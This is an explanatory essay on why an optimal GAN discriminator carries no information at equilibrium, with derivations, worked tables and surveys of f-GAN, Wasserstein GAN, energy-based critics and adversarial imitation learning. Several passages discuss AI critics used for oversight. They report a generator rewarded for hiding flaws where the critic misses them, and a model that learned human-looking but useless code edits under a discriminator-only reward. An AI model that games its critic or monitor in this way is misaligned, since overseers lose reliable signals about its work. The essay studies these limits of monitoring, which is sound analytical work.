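# Why an optimal adversarial critic carries no information at equilibrium

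## The generator, the critic and what equilibrium means

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing with each other. The generator produces samples, such as pictures of faces or handwritten digits. The discriminator takes in a sample and estimates the probability that it is real, meaning that it comes from a collection of genuine examples rather than from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving because the other does.

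Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if both networks could represent any function, the contest would have exactly one solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. Princeton University's *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a course on deep learning, calls the discriminator at this point "maximally confused". Training improves the discriminator along the way, but if training succeeds completely, the discriminator's output is the same for every sample and so carries no information about any particular one.

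The same puzzle arises for critics in general. A critic is any model trained to find fault with another model's outputs or to tell them apart from a reference set. In a GAN, the critic is the discriminator. The overseer is the human who reads the critic's output and decides whether to trust the generator.

### The training loop

The generator takes noise, a new list of random numbers for each sample, and produces output in the same form as the real data. If the real data are small colour photographs, it produces small colour pictures. The discriminator takes one picture x, either real or generated, without a label showing which, and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1.

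For a real picture the discriminator earns log D(x), and for a generated one it earns log(1 − D(x)). With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 earns about −0.11 if the picture is real and about −2.30 if it is fake, so confident mistakes are expensive. An output of 0.5 earns −0.69 either way. The generator's reward runs in the other direction: it does well when the discriminator gives its pictures high numbers. A single quantity covers both players:

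V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z, and E stands for the average. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

In each round, the program first draws small, equal-sized batches of noise and real examples, runs the real and generated pictures through the discriminator, and shifts the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V. Then it generates pictures from new noise and shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers V. The method allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one in their experiments because it required the least computation.

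The generator learns from a gradient and never receives a real picture. For every pixel, the gradient shows whether a slightly brighter value would have raised or lowered the discriminator's output. Goodfellow (2016) observed in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that, seen this way, the discriminator is "more like a teacher" than an adversary. The gradient passes any difference the discriminator detects between real and fake pictures to the generator, and the next update adjusts the generator to reduce it.

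The uninformative answer also depends on the batch sizes. Because they are equal, half of the discriminator's inputs are real, and its best answer without using the picture is 0.5. If the program mixed three real pictures with every fake, that answer would be 0.75.

### Games, values and equilibria

The contest over V is a zero-sum game, meaning that each player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A player can use a pure strategy, which is a fixed choice of action, or a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Two strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) if neither player would gain by being the only one to change strategy.

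In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better with a different throw. At equilibrium, both players choose each throw with probability one third. Each then averages zero whatever the other does, so zero is the value of the game, the average payoff that each player can guarantee. In a game that favors one player, the value is some other number V. According to lecture notes from Washington University in St. Louis (2023), one player can then guarantee an average of at least V, and the other at least −V.

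John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value. This is the minimax theorem. If A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

and the common number is the value. On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the second replies as damagingly as possible. On the right, the second player commits first. According to the theorem the order makes no difference, provided that both can randomise. The proviso matters: a player who had to announce a single throw of rock-paper-scissors in advance would lose every time.

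The theorem does not apply directly to a GAN, because the players choose network weights from a continuum, and some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value. The standard proofs for GANs avoid this problem by letting the players pick any function, but they depend on a convexity property that, as Goodfellow pointed out, is lost when the players are networks with adjustable weights. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so the term log(1 − D) goes flat and the generator gets almost no gradient. Practitioners therefore often train the generator to raise log D on its pictures instead, which keeps the same fixed point but means the game is no longer zero-sum.

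At equilibrium, neither the generator nor the critic can improve by changing alone, regardless of how good either one is. The changes available to each depend on its network, so two weak networks can be at equilibrium because neither can represent a change that would help it.

Equilibria can also differ greatly between games. In the ideal GAN, the critic's output is constant. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, the critic might pass or reject the same generator output at random, so a single verdict may be noise, like a single throw in rock-paper-scissors.

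### Four questions for a critic

How much an overseer can learn from an equilibrium critic depends on the question. The critic's output carries information about a question if the probability of that output depends on the true answer. People easily confuse four questions: where the sample came from, how good it is, whether the game has reached equilibrium, and whether the critic would catch a flaw if there were one.

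A GAN's discriminator is trained only to tell whether a sample is real or generated. Its ideal output is the share of real examples among all the samples that look like the one it is given. A blurry photograph should therefore score high if it resembles the real collection, and a beautiful fake should score low if some detail gives it away. Researchers now train discriminators on text as well. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained one to distinguish a small language model's answers from those of GPT-5-Chat, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a critic that learns to distinguish a model's answers from an expert's.

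The discriminator's score estimates how likely a sample is to be real. Early fakes are usually worse than real samples, so the score often tracks quality at first, but a sample can look real without being good. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair faulty Python programs, using a reward that multiplied two signals: whether the repaired program passed its tests, and the discriminator's probability that a human had written the repair. When they removed the tests and trained on the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits, and its accuracy did not improve.

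Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) met the same problem from the critic's side in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the critic learns to recognise style if all expert reasoning is labelled good and all model reasoning bad. They instead labelled model reasoning good when it reached the expert's answer, and added expert reasoning with planted errors to the bad examples. They acknowledge that matching answers are only a rough stand-in for sound reasoning, but the change makes authorship an unreliable guide to the label.

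A single discriminator output can't establish that the game has reached equilibrium, because equilibrium depends on both models and their training. A randomly initialised discriminator typically outputs something near one half, just as one at equilibrium does. The meaning of a score also changes during training. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied discriminators that compare a "student" language model with its "teacher". The ideal score for an answer depends on how likely the current student is to produce it, so that score changes with every update to the student. If a type of failure happens to be missing from the latest batch, it drops out of the discriminator's training, even if the student could easily produce it again. To address this, they filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from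 earlier in training.

The remaining question is whether the critic would catch a flaw in outputs that the generator may not currently be producing. This is measured by the critic's power, the probability that it flags a flaw when one is present. Power needs to be considered alongside the false-alarm rate, the probability that the critic flags an output with no flaw, because a critic that flags every output has perfect power but is useless.

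The training game in *RLAC* (2025) shows why a critic's ability is hard to judge from its scores. A critic model has to name one specific thing that is probably wrong with a generator's output, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail, and an external validator checks it. If the validator confirms the flaw, the critic gets 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. If the critic starts to score 0 round after round, the generator may have stopped making mistakes, or the critic may be bad at finding the ones that remain, and the score is the same either way.

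The critic's output carries strictly no information only about a sample's origin and quality, and only under conditions on what each model can represent, whether training has reached equilibrium, and what the generator gains from a higher score. A flat output is some evidence that the game has settled, though that evidence can be weak, since an untrained discriminator can also give a flat output. A flat output on the generator's current samples doesn't establish whether the critic would catch a flaw.

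### When the critic finds nothing

The critics in these experiments supply scores to an optimiser during training, but other critics produce output for people to read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI that checks every proposed change to the company's own code and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself.

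The developers deliberately accepted lower recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds, to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. That seems sensible for a product, but it makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code has no bugs than it would be from a more sensitive reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues list overreliance as a serious risk and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review "as a guarantee of safety".

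Some evidence suggests that people adjust their own checking to the critic's. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the 322 who answered a question about their own reviewing, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees who trusted AI review with low-level defects were less worried about leaving those defects to it. These are self-reports from one company, and the shift may well be a good use of scarce attention, but it makes what the critic misses matter more.

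The same difficulty arises in medicine. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of the system's miss rate. Their example is a hypothetical radiology department whose software catches 95% of lung nodules. A protocol can require the radiologist to record an independent opinion before seeing a flagged finding, but nothing triggers that step when the software flags nothing. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurement of how common the habit is.

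If software catches 95% of nodules, a clean scan is good news, partly because nodules don't adapt to the software. But a generator trained against a critic does adapt, because it is rewarded when the critic finds no flaws. The reward is the same whether the flaws are gone or have only moved to where the critic misses them.

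## Why the ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere

In an ideal GAN, the discriminator can represent any function, so it can detect any difference between real and generated samples. The generator can therefore succeed only by removing those differences. A short derivation shows that the discriminator then outputs one half everywhere.

### The best discriminator against a fixed generator

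Write p_data(x) for the probability that a real example is x, and p_g(x) for the probability that the generator produces x. The discriminator's payoff from the previous section then becomes a sum over every possible x (or an integral, if x varies continuously):

V(D, G) = Σ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))]

While the generator stays fixed, so do both probabilities. An ideal discriminator can choose its output for each x separately, so it maximises the sum by maximising each term. For a single x, call the two probabilities a and b and the output y. The term is a log y + b log(1 − y), and its slope is a/y − b/(1 − y). The slope falls steadily as y rises and reaches zero at y = a/(a + b), so the maximum is there. The optimal discriminator is therefore

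D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Because half of all inputs are real, Bayes' rule gives the same answer.

The derivation assumes that the discriminator can set its output for each picture independently, which a real network can't do because all its outputs depend on the same weights. The formula also applies only to pictures that the real data or the generator can produce. For any other picture, a and b are both zero, so every output gives the same score and the theory doesn't determine which one the discriminator chooses. Goodfellow avoids this case by assuming that both probabilities are above zero everywhere. Without that assumption, "one half everywhere" means one half on every picture that either source can produce.

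### The best generator against that discriminator

Substituting D* into V gives the generator's score against a discriminator that always replies perfectly:

C(G) = Σ p_data log [p_data / (p_data + p_g)] + Σ p_g log [p_g / (p_data + p_g)]

Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Each denominator is 2m, so each sum contributes a −log 2, and what remains is a comparison of each distribution with m:

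C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, so

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The generator is trained to minimize C. The lowest value is −log 4, about −1.39, and the generator reaches it only when p_g = p_data. The two probabilities in D* are then equal for every x, so D*(x) is one half.

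Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generator's distribution p_g converges to the data distribution if it improves in small enough steps and the discriminator reaches its optimum after each one. For any fixed discriminator, V is linear in the probabilities p_g. The best discriminator's payoff is the maximum of many such functions, so it is convex, and the generator can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The payoff loses this convexity when it is a function of a network's weights instead of p_g, so the proof doesn't cover generators trained by adjusting weights.

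### A worked example

Suppose a discriminator's only input is how sharp a photograph is. Half of the real photographs are sharp, 30% are slightly blurred and 20% are badly blurred. The generator produces too many sharp photographs.

| | Sharp | Slightly blurred | Badly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collection | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Generator | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two (m) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
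| Ideal discriminator's output | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Output once the generator matches the collection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a sharp photograph the output is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.42. The KL divergence from the average of the two distributions is about 0.021 for the real collection and 0.023 for the generator, so the JSD is about 0.022 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats.) The discriminator's payoff is −1.386 + 0.044, or about −1.342. If the generator changes its proportions to match the real collection's 50%, 30% and 20%, the JSD falls to zero and the payoff falls to −1.386, the same payoff a discriminator gets by outputting 0.5 every time.

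Before the generator matches the data, the ideal discriminator gives its lowest scores to the sharp photographs and its highest to the badly blurred ones. An overseer who used these scores to choose the best photographs would pick the most blurred ones. The scores are still correct, because a sharp photograph is more likely to be fake here. As Goodfellow explains, the discriminator's output is high where the generator produces too few samples and low where it produces too many.

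At every stage of training, the output is a ratio of probabilities, not a measure of quality, and it depends on what the generator currently produces. If this generator overcorrected to 30% sharp, 30% slightly blurred and 40% badly blurred photographs, the score of a sharp photograph would rise from 0.42 to about 0.63, and the score of a badly blurred one would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

The discriminator's average output is also a poor measure of progress. Over an even mix of real and generated photographs, the ideal discriminator's average is exactly 0.5 both before and after the generator matches the real distribution, and only the spread of the scores changes.

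### The information in a sample

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a photograph comes from the real collection (heads) or the generator (tails), and someone who sees the photograph has to guess how the coin landed. The mutual information between the coin and the photograph is the average amount by which seeing the photograph reduces uncertainty about the coin. *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (Hoyos Osorio, Skean and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard result that this mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

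The identity is easiest to see through entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random draw is. Mutual information is the entropy of a photograph when the coin's result is hidden, minus its average entropy when the result is known. In the example, these entropies are 0.938 and 0.916 nats, so the mutual information is 0.022 nats, the same as the JSD.

A fair coin has 0.693 nats of uncertainty, so one photograph removes about 3% of it. Princeton University's course chapter gives a more tangible measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It equals the largest gap any yes-or-no classifier can achieve between how often it accepts real samples and how often it accepts fakes. Here the distance is 0.2, so the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

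Small amounts of information add up over many samples. The proportions in a batch of 100 independent photographs, all from one source, would usually favour that source by odds of thousands to one. At equilibrium a larger batch doesn't help, because the two distributions are identical and any batch of independent draws is equally probable under both.

Once the distributions match, the mutual information between the photograph and the coin is zero. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. No analysis of the photograph, whether it is a larger network's output, a written critique or an expert's opinion, can therefore provide any information about the coin.

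This covers only what someone can work out from the sample itself. A person who also had the original collection could check whether the photograph was in it.

The theorem also concerns only whether a sample is real or generated. If 20% of the collection is badly blurred, a generator that matches it perfectly will also make 20% of its photographs badly blurred. A person or a program that measures sharpness could still identify them. The ideal discriminator is useless for this because it gives every photograph the same output, discarding the information about quality in its input.

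### How the result depends on the objective

The value one half comes from the rewards in the original game. Practitioners sometimes soften the discriminator's training labels, for example by using 0.9 instead of 1 for real samples, to keep it from becoming overconfident. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a survey, gives the optimal output as (α p_data + β p_g)/(p_data + p_g), where α is the label for real samples and β the label for generated ones. Once the distributions match, this equals (α + β)/2, so with labels of 0.9 and 0, every sample scores 0.45. That score reflects only the choice of labels, though an overseer might mistake it for weak evidence that the samples are generated.

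Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, extended the method to a whole family of measures called f-divergences. Each one starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages f(p_data/p_g) over the generator's samples. The critic, T, now outputs a number that need not be a probability, and its payoff is

E[T(x)] over real samples − E[f*(T(x))] over generated samples

where f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined by f*(t) = max over u of (ut − f(u)).

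The optimal output can again be found separately for each x. Dividing the payoff at x by p_g(x) leaves rt − f*(t), where r = p_data(x)/p_g(x) and t is the critic's output. Its maximum is f(r), which the critic reaches at t = f′(r). When the distributions match, r is 1 for every x and the optimal critic outputs the constant f′(1).

The table applies several of these critics to the three kinds of photograph. The first row gives the original discriminator's output as a probability.

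| Objective | Optimal output | Sharp | Slightly blurred | Badly blurred | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | r/(1 + r) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1 + log r | 0.66 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | −1/r | −1.40 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Pearson χ² | 2(r − 1) | −0.57 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The four critics' outputs are on different scales, but they rank the photographs in the same order because each output rises with r. Nowozin and colleagues suggest classing samples with outputs above f′(1) as real and those with outputs below it as generated. At equilibrium, the output for every sample equals f′(1).

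The Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) introduced in *Wasserstein GAN*, works differently. It measures the distance between two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. An equivalent definition uses a critic f:

W(p_data, p_g) = max over f of (E[f(x)] over real samples − E[f(x)] over generated samples)

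The maximum is taken over 1-Lipschitz functions, whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that f is called a "critic" rather than a "discriminator" because it isn't trained to classify.

The three kinds of photograph are at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of blur. Before the generator's distribution matches the real one, an optimal critic outputs the amount of blur. Its average is 0.7 on the real collection and 0.4 on the generator's photographs, so the distance is 0.3. Once the distributions match, both averages are 0.7 and the difference between them is zero. The difference would also be zero for a critic that rewarded sharpness or gave every photograph the same score, because any critic has the same average over two identical distributions.

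At this point every allowed critic is optimal, so maximizing the critic's payoff does not determine its scores. If the scores are flat, the explanation must come from the generator's side of the equilibrium. An overseer could learn something about quality from a critic that still outputs the amount of blur, but couldn't tell from the payoff that the critic was scoring blur. Even that critic's scores carry no information about whether a sample is real or generated, because the data-processing inequality holds for every objective.

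### When the distributions don't overlap

At the opposite extreme, no output of the generator could appear in the real data. For every x, one of the two probabilities in D* is then zero, so the ideal discriminator outputs 1 on real samples and 0 on fakes. The JSD takes its maximum value of log 2, and a single sample is enough to determine whether it came from the data or the generator.

A perfect discriminator identifies the origin of every sample but provides almost no information for improving the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that if the real and generated samples occupy separate, bounded regions, there is a perfect discriminator that is flat around every sample. Slightly changing a pixel in a generated image leaves the output at 0, so the output doesn't show which changes would make the image more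 realistic. They also proved that if a discriminator's outputs and slopes together differ from the perfect ones by less than ε, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights. At ε = 0.01, that is about 1% of M. The usual remedy is to reward the generator with log D instead, which avoids the flat region, but they found that training then became very unstable.

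Complete separation can occur however good the generated pictures are. In Nowozin and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, a list of 100 random numbers determined all 784 pixels of each picture. Such a generator can reach only a thin surface within the space of possible pictures. There is good evidence that real images also lie close to a thin surface. Two such surfaces will almost never coincide over a substantial area, much as two curves drawn at random on a page cross at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists and the JSD is log 2, even if the surfaces are extremely close.

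An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how abrupt the change can be. The real data are points spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and the generator produces points along an identical segment shifted sideways by a distance θ. If θ is 0, the JSD is zero and the ideal discriminator outputs one half. If θ is anything else, even a millionth, the JSD is log 2 and the ideal discriminator is always right. The discriminator's success therefore doesn't show how far the generated distribution is from the real one.

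The Wasserstein distance in this example is |θ|, so it shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other, and the critic's slope gives the generator a direction to move in. In experiments on pictures of bedrooms, Arjovsky and colleagues found that the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the pictures visibly improved. That estimate applies to the generator's output as a whole, not to single pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, cautions that limiting the critic's slope doesn't guarantee that a trained network has found the best critic.

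Arjovsky and Bottou tested for separation in practice. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even after 25 passes, when they judged the generated pictures "remarkably good".

Perfect accuracy on the training samples doesn't establish that the real and generated distributions barely overlap, or even that they differ. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) pointed out in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that two finite sets of samples from a continuous distribution will almost surely have no member in common. A large enough discriminator can then learn to give 1 to every real training example and 0 to every generated one, even when both sets come from the same distribution and the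 theoretical optimum is one half everywhere. A better test is whether the discriminator can still separate real and generated samples it has never seen.

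## Why a generator at rest needs a flat critic, and how an extra training term changes that

The derivation of D* = 1/2 finds the discriminator's best response to a generator, then sets the generated and real distributions equal. This method doesn't pick out a single Wasserstein critic, because every allowed critic has the same payoff once the distributions match. A second argument starts from the generator's reward and covers both kinds of critic.

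### The indifference condition

Let s(x) be the generator's reward from the critic for output x. In the original GAN, s(x) = −log(1 − D(x)), which rises with D(x). If the generator produces x with probability p(x), its average reward is Σ p(x)s(x). The generator is at rest if no change to p would raise this average while the critic stays fixed.

Suppose the generator produces both x₁ and x₂, and the critic scores x₂ higher. Moving a small amount of probability ε from x₁ to x₂ changes the average reward by

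ε [s(x₂) − s(x₁)]

which is positive, so the generator wasn't at rest. At rest, therefore, every output in the generator's support (the outputs it produces with positive probability) has the same score. An output outside the support can't score higher than that, or the generator would gain by starting to produce it, but it can score lower.

In a mixed equilibrium, every action that a player uses earns that player the same expected payoff. Game theorists call this the indifference condition. If one player in rock-paper-scissors threw rock too often, paper would earn more than the other throws and the opponent would switch to it. A generator that produces many different outputs is playing a mixed strategy, with the critic's scores as its payoffs.

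Suppose the critic outputs the amount of blur in a photograph, from 0 to 2. Once the generator matches the collection, the critic can't raise its payoff, but the generator can raise its average score from 0.7 to 2 by producing only badly blurred photographs. The critic would then do best to reverse its scores, and the generator would gain by producing only sharp photographs. The matched generator stays where it is only if the critic gives all three kinds of photograph the same score.

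A flat critic gives the same reward to every distribution over the same outputs, so it neither moves the generator nor holds it in place. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) pointed out in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that this seems to imply that training can't be stable. But the critic also updates, so if the generator drifts towards sharp photographs, the critic begins to score them lower, which pushes the generator back. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that small simultaneous updates to both networks bring the original GAN back to a nearby equilibrium, under some fairly strong conditions, while a Wasserstein GAN can circle the equilibrium forever.

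Training can also pass through the flat point without stopping there. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tracked a critic's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random real example above a random fake, which is 0.5 for guessing. On examples the critic hadn't seen, the AUC fell from about 0.62 to 0.51 after 20 to 25 training steps. It then climbed back to about 0.64 as the generator's reward kept rising but no longer tracked the realism of its output. By step 50, one of three training runs was worse than the baseline model and the other two were roughly level with it.

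### Adding a second training signal

In *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Dai, Almahairi and colleagues traced the flat critic to its role as the generator's only source of training signal. If the distributions match but the critic still scores some samples higher than others, the generator will shift towards those samples, and nothing will counteract the shift, so the distributions will stop matching. The researchers therefore added a term to the generator's objective to counteract this shift.

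Their critic assigns each sample a cost c(x), which is low for samples that look real. The two players compete over

max over c of min over p_gen of: E[c(x)] over generated samples − E[c(x)] over real samples + K(p_gen)

where K is a convex function of the generator's distribution. Write K′(x) for the slope of K with respect to p_gen(x), which is how fast K grows as the generator produces x more often. Moving probability ε from x₁ to x₂ now changes the generator's loss by

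ε [c(x₂) + K′(x₂) − c(x₁) − K′(x₁)]

At rest, c + K′ must be the same for every output in the support. The generator is still indifferent among these outputs, but the cost c alone no longer has to be flat, because differences in K′ can cancel differences in c.

Dai and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 gives the exact solution. They rewrote the game as a constrained problem: minimise K(p_gen) subject to p_gen(x) = p_data(x) for every x. The costs c(x) are then the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints, which measure how much K would fall if each constraint were slightly looser. The standard conditions for an optimum (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions) give p_gen = p_data and

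c*(x) = −K′(x) − λ + μ(x)

with the slope taken at p_data. The constant λ is the same for every x, and the theory doesn't determine it. The last term, μ(x), is zero wherever real data can occur and can be any non-negative number elsewhere.

What the critic retains therefore depends on K. The table gives the optimal cost for three choices, with the undetermined constant set to zero.

| K | Optimal cost | Sharp (50%) | Slightly blurred (30%) | Badly blurred (20%) |
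|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, Σ p log p | −log p_data(x) | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Half the squared norm, ½ Σ p² | −p_data(x) | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With negative entropy, the cost is minus the log of the data's density, called the energy in physics and machine learning. With the squared norm, it is minus the density. If K is constant, it adds no training signal, so the critic is flat on the support and only μ(x) remains. However, μ(x) is a weak test of whether a sample could be real, because it can also be zero for impossible samples.

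The entropy term also raises the generator's loss if it moves away from its current distribution. If the generator shifted ten percentage points of its output from slightly blurred photographs to sharp ones, its average cost would fall by 0.051. But its entropy would fall by 0.079, so its total loss would rise by 0.028.

An overseer could learn from this critic how common a kind of photograph is in the collection, but not whether a particular photograph is real or good. Badly blurred photographs score worst here only because they are the rarest.

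### Whether trained critics retain the density

Dai and colleagues tested this on points in a plane, where they could compare the critic's scores with the true distribution. One data set had four equal clusters, one had two clusters with 90% and 10% of the points, and one had 200 small clusters arranged in two spirals. Computing a generator network's entropy exactly is impractical, so they tried two approximations. One uses each generated point's nearest neighbours to decide which way to move it so that the points spread out. The other trains an extra network to estimate a bound on the entropy.

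They converted each critic's costs into a distribution by giving a location with cost c a probability proportional to exp(−c). The table shows the KL divergence of the true distribution from the critic's, so lower is better.

| Training method | Four clusters | Two uneven clusters | Two spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 2.06 | 2.50 | 1.09 |
| Cost critic, constant K | 2.11 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
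| Entropy term, extra network | 0.64 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Entropy term, nearest neighbours | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

All four methods produced good samples, but the critics from the first two methods were nearly flat wherever there was data. On the uneven clusters, the original GAN's generator had a divergence of 0.05, compared with 2.50 for its discriminator.

An entropy term doesn't guarantee a trustworthy critic, though. On the uneven clusters, the version with the extra network wrongly gave the rarer cluster the lower cost. Dai and colleagues found that its entropy gradients pointed in the wrong directions and were large enough to outweigh the critic's. The generator still matched the data well, again with a divergence of about 0.05, so an overseer who checked only the samples would not have known that the costs were wrong.

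They also trained on images of the handwritten digit 1 and had the critics rank 1,000 images, half real and half generated. The nearest-neighbour critic ranked images close to the average 1 highest, and ranked steeply slanted digits, very thick or thin ones, and some in a typewriter style lowest. Neither of the critics trained without an entropy term produced as clear an ordering. The theory predicts these results, but the ranking is of limited use to an overseer because a legible 1 in an unusual style scores badly.

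The entropy term didn't harm the generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Its samples had an Inception score (an automatic measure of image quality and variety) of 7.07, compared with 6.74 for the same architecture with a constant K. The experiment didn't test whether the critic's costs were accurate.

### Why the same term doesn't work in the original GAN

Adding K to an ordinary GAN doesn't make the discriminator informative when the generator matches the data. K depends only on the generator, so it drops out of the discriminator's problem, and the discriminator's best output is still one half for every input.

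Suppose the generator in the photograph example gets an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1. The bonus favours an even spread, so the generator settles at about 47% sharp, 31% slightly blurred and 22% badly blurred. The ideal discriminator then outputs 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 respectively. These scores contain information, but only about the error the bonus introduced.

Dai and colleagues showed that the same applies to every GAN based on an f-divergence, because the critic's output is completely determined once the generated distribution matches the real one. In their own game, as in the Wasserstein GAN, the critic's objective does not determine its scores at that point, so the extra training term K can set them through the generator's side of the game.

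### A reward estimate inside a flat discriminator

A discriminator can also output one half everywhere and still contain information. Researchers developed this idea for imitation learning, where the generator is a policy, which gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The real data are recordings of an expert performing the task.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the plain version. Its discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates whether the pair came from the expert or the policy. On nine simulated control tasks, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the hardest, a walking humanoid, they equalled the expert. The method deliberately skips inferring the expert's goals. At the optimum, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so those goals can't be recovered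 from it.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a different discriminator for generators whose probabilities can be calculated. It inserts the known p_gen into the ideal formula, p_data/(p_data + p_gen), so the network has to learn only p_data. The best estimate of p_data doesn't depend on the generator.

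Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to single actions:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

The network learns f, and the program supplies π(a|s). When the policy matches the expert, D is one half for every action, so exp f(s, a) must equal the expert's probability of taking that action. If the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, then f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, while D is 0.5 for both.

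This is consistent with the indifference argument. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). At equilibrium this reward is zero for every action, so it is flat. The −log π term is an entropy bonus, and f has the same role as the negative of the cost in Dai and colleagues' first case.

Treating f as an estimate of reward requires an assumption about the expert. Fu and colleagues assume that the expert's probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the reward it leads to. Then f is the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the expert's overall prospects in that state. If the expert has a pointless habit, f will be high for that habit too.

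There is also a sense in which f tells an overseer nothing new. At equilibrium it equals log π(a|s), which anyone with access to the policy's probabilities could read directly. The more useful step is to separate the goal from the actions that happen to achieve it in one environment. That is hard because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes the best policy, whatever the function Φ (γ is the discount applied to later rewards). Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

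f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They proved that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, g recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned the advantage instead. When Fu and colleagues changed the environment's rules, a new policy trained on that version's reward did only slightly better than random.

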